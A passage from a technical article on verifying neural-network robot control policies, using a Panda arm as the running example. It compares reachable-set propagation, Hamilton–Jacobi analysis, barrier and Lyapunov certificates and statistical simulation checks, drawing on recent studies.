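For the first joint, *v*max is 2.62 radians per second, *a* is 6 radians per second squared and *v*₀ is 0.66 radians per second. The joint may therefore move at full speed only when it is more than 51 degrees from its limit. At 10 degrees from the limit, its maximum speed is 45 degrees per second. The maximum is zero in the last 2.1 degrees, a range almost as wide as the 2-degree band. The Panda network could not follow such a rule because none of its nine inputs is a speed, so its band has to allow for the worst case.

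Widening the band compensates for errors, delays and overshoot only if they have known upper bounds. The Panda also has a guiding mode for moving the arm by hand, and no band protects against a push of unknown size.

A wider band doesn't help after retraining either. The proof covers only the old weights, and even a short training run can change which rotation scores highest, so the verifier has to run again. Switching to a new arm also requires caution, because its joint limits may differ. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3 Datasheet* (2026), the sixth joint turns from 25 to 265 degrees, compared with −1 to 215 on the Panda. If engineers kept the old input scaling, the policy could turn that joint 26 degrees past its new lower limit without breaking any proved rule.

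### Avoiding obstacles

A joint's distance from its limit is a single number that changes only when that joint rotates, and by a known amount. Only the outward rotation reduces it. The distance to an obstacle is more complicated. A 2-degree turn of the first joint moves the hand by 30 millimetres when the arm is stretched out, but hardly at all when the hand is close to the axis. The same turn may also move the hand away from the obstacle and the elbow towards it.

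A rule such as "never turn left when an obstacle is close on the left" also doesn't account for where the permitted actions lead. In a narrowing passage, a wheeled robot can obey the rule at every step, turning away from one wall and then the other, until every possible action leads to a collision. The Panda policy could get into a similar position because it has no output for standing still. If the obstacle moves, the distance to it may shrink whatever the policy does.

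Jumping World is an exception because its moves have predictable results. An arm near a fixed obstacle could get a comparable guarantee if a verifier showed that, from every collision-free posture, the policy's chosen rotation takes the arm to another collision-free posture without hitting anything on the way. But calculating the next posture requires a geometric model of the arm and the obstacle, so this is already a small closed-loop verification. The verification would also fail if the policy could reach even one posture with no safe rotation.

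### Reaching the target

An arm that stays within its limits may never do anything useful. A policy that turned the first joint alternately left and right in the middle of its range would obey all twelve rules forever. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which must hold at every moment, from properties that must hold at least once, such as reaching a destination.

Proving that the arm reaches its target requires a measure of progress. Suppose each target had one correct final angle for every joint, and the policy always turned some joint 2 degrees closer to its final angle. The six joints' ranges add up to 1,586 degrees, so the arm would arrive within about 793 steps. This, too, would follow from a one-step rule, but checking it would require the final angles, which are not among the network's inputs, and the rule would forbid every detour around an obstacle.

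### Closed-loop methods

When no simple induction is available, the verifier needs an explicit model of the robot. The main methods differ in what that model must contain and how strong a guarantee they give.

| Method | Model it assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | equations or a trained network that predict the next state, with bounds on the uncertainty | the state stays inside the computed sets for a fixed time |
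| Hamilton–Jacobi analysis | equations with few state variables, and bounds on the errors | safety under the worst permitted errors for a fixed time, up to the numerical accuracy of the grid |
| Barrier and Lyapunov functions | equations that hold throughout the certified region | safety or arrival, with no time limit |
| Statistical checks | a simulator, and a distribution of starting states and disturbances | a failure probability below a stated level, with a stated confidence |

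None of these guarantees covers differences between the model and the real robot, unless the model includes bounds on them.

### Propagating reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a given time. The program starts with a box of possible states and bounds the network's actions on that box, as in one-step verification. It then uses the model to compute where those actions could lead, encloses the result in a new set, and repeats this for each step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for that many steps.

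The computed sets tend to grow faster than the true uncertainty. Suppose a joint is within 10 degrees of its target angle, and the policy turns it by half the remaining error at each step. After one step, the error is at most 5 degrees. A program that bounds the error and the rotation separately gets −10 to 10 for the error and −5 to 5 for the rotation, so it computes a new error of −15 to 15. After five steps, the true error is at most about 0.3 degrees, but the computed bound is 76 degrees. Writing both quantities in terms of the initial error *e* avoids this, because *e* − *e*/2 is exactly *e*/2.

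Enclosing each set in a simple shape adds more excess, known as the wrapping effect. If the robot's motion rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. After ten such steps the box has 1,024 times the original area, although the true set has not grown.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) limit this growth by describing each set as a linear function of the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error. In their manipulation task, the robot must push a T-shaped block to a goal while keeping it out of a forbidden area. They trained a network on random interactions to predict how the block moves. A planner compares many sequences of pushes, computes the reachable sets for each, and penalises sequences whose sets are unsafe or too large.

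On a real Kuka arm, the planner ran about ten times a second, or five with an extra refinement step. This is fast enough for control, but the hardware test was qualitative and gave no success rate. The guarantee applies only to the trained model of the block, as Shen and Chou acknowledge, so a real block that slides further than predicted can leave the computed set. They suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error. Their method is designed for smooth motion, and they list tasks with a lot of contact among its remaining difficulties, which seriously restricts its use for manipulation.

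A test on a simulated planar arm with ten joints shows roughly how loose the sets are. The joint speeds were uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the test covered 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. In one direction, the computed range of hand positions was 1.8 times as wide as the range from 100,000 simulated runs, and in the other it was 2.0 times as wide. Dividing the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4 and took 0.39 seconds. Since simulated runs can miss the extremes, the true over-estimate may be smaller.

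The largest test had six quadrotors (small aircraft with four rotors), whose combined state has 72 variables. The calculation took 0.2 seconds, and the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling. The number of state variables is therefore less of an obstacle than it once was.

Long movements are still difficult to verify. For a single quadrotor with a trained controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original time span and 18.6 times over a span five times as long. The second figure excludes the 42 percent of runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the range of starting orientations into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24 percent.

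### The worst case on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis computes a value for every state instead of enclosing a set at each step, so it avoids the wrapping effect. The value is the robot's smallest distance from failure within the time limit under the worst permitted errors. A positive value means the robot stays safe. The program starts at the time limit, where the value is the state's current distance from failure, and works backwards in time over a grid of states.

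Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to robots that misjudge their own position. One of their examples is a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. They set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. With bounds covering up to 99.68 percent of those errors, the aircraft provably stayed on the runway for the full 20 seconds. At 99.7 percent, the original controller was unsafe, though other settings of its two parameters still passed.

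The proof does not cover the remaining errors, which affect about one test image in 300, or images unlike those in the test set. But the analysis shows an engineer how much error a controller can tolerate and which sequence of errors would drive the aircraft off the runway.

Lin and colleagues' second example, a rover that navigates in the dark, shows how random simulation can miss such sequences. They simulated 10,000 runs from each point on a grid of starting states, with random errors in the rover's estimate of its position. The results had settled after a tenth of the runs, yet they missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision. For example, if a collision requires the error to point the same way 20 times in a row, independent random errors would cause it in only about one run in a million. Whether that case matters depends on the source of the errors, because a misaligned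 camera can produce an error in the same direction every time.

The study also measured the wrapping effect by comparing the new method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets. Both were used to analyse the same small network steering a rover around one obstacle. The set of states that NNV 2.0 could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the new method's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

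The method is hard to use on an arm because of the size of its grid. For the rover, the grid had 100 million points covering three state variables and time, and bounding the network's outputs on it took about 30 minutes. A grid with 100 values for each of the Panda's six joint angles has a trillion points, even with a fixed target and joint speeds left out. At the same rate, bounding the outputs would take about seven months.

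### Training for verifiability

Engineers can also make a policy easier to verify by changing how they train it. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute reachable sets in every training round and penalise the policy when the sets are large, touch an obstacle or miss the goal. The training uses no separate reward from the environment.

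They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass two obstacles. A simple linear policy avoided both in sampled runs, but its computed sets overlapped one of them, so the verifier could not prove it safe. A network with three small hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets stayed clear of both obstacles.

A second comparison varied only the penalty on large sets. Policies trained with penalty weights of 4 and 0.05 moved the robot in almost the same way, but the computed sets were much tighter with the weight of 4. Whether a verifier can prove a policy safe therefore depends partly on how the policy's network computes the actions, not only on what the robot does. The method also worked on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps. Both examples used exact equations and a small set of starting states, so they do not show how well the method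 would work on a real robot.

Shen and Chou used similar penalties for the block-pushing task and found much tighter sets with only a slight loss of accuracy. Training the Panda's policy this way might reduce the number of pieces a verifier has to check, but the policy would still need a final proof.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets normally cover a fixed number of steps, but they can be extended indefinitely. If every state in a set leads to another state in the same set, the robot can never leave it. Chaudhury and colleagues found such a set for the wheeled robot by checking that the computed set at step 23 lay entirely inside the one at step 22. The set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal measured 1 by 1, so the proof guarantees only that the robot stays in the general area of the goal, not that it stays at the goal.

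A barrier function puts the same idea into a formula. It is a function *B* of the state that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If *B* is at least zero now, it must also be at least zero after the next step. For the Panda's first joint, *B*(*q*) = 166 − |*q*| is a barrier function, and the induction from the band rule proves that it never becomes negative.

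A Lyapunov function proves arrival or stability instead. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. In the reaching example, the number of 2-degree turns remaining is a Lyapunov function. Because it decreases by one at each step, its starting value also gives the maximum number of steps the movement can take.

Both kinds of function are called certificates, and finding one is usually difficult. Engineers can sometimes derive it from the robot's equations. Otherwise they may train a network to serve as the certificate, but then a verifier has to prove that this second network satisfies the conditions throughout the region. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Errors in the robot's estimate of its state also make a certificate harder to find. Lin and colleagues note that one type of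 barrier function designed for such errors may not exist when the errors are large.

### Statistical checks of simulated movements

Simulating whole movements requires neither a certificate nor equations that a verifier can analyse. The tester runs the policy many times, with starting states and disturbances drawn at random, and counts the failures. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if none of 459 runs fails, the tester can be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 percent.

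In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build this check into training. They start with a small region of states for which a Lyapunov function proves that a simple linear controller works. They train a network on that region, test it on random runs, and add any failures as new training cases. Once the network passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

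For CartPole and a quadrotor, the method's final regions were 6.14 and 224 times as large as the certified ones, respectively. If these are ratios of volume, both correspond to a region about 1.57 times as wide in each direction, because CartPole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

Four policies trained by standard reinforcement learning and its variants failed the same check, although their average rewards had converged to similar levels. On the original regions, they broke the safety limits in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of CartPole runs and 5.3 to 47.6 percent of quadrotor runs. But the comparison favours the new method because only its policies could learn from failures found during verification.

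Repeated attempts also weaken the stated confidence. Each test has at most a 1 percent chance of passing a policy whose failure probability is above 1 percent. If 20 such policies were tested in turn, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 18 percent. A fresh and stricter test of the final policy would fix this, and simulated runs take little compute.

Curcio and colleagues then compared three controllers on real machines: a network trained with random noise in its observations and actions, a network trained without noise, and the linear controller. On the real CartPole, without added disturbances, the network trained with noise settled in 58 to 85 steps and the one trained without it took 699 to 941, although both had passed the simulated check without a violation. When a large fan disturbed the quadrotor, both networks completed the course and the linear controller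 failed.

Some of their verified policies failed when tested elsewhere. The networks from the first stage of training had passed the check on the original region, but the first-stage CartPole network trained without noise could not balance the pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor network completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. The statistical guarantee covered only the first simulator and the chosen distribution of starting states and disturbances.

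For the Panda, a simulator could check whole reaching movements, including the motors, delays and obstacles that the one-step rule leaves out. But showing that failures are very rare would take millions of simulated movements, and the simulator would have to be accurate enough for the measured failure rate to apply to the real arm.
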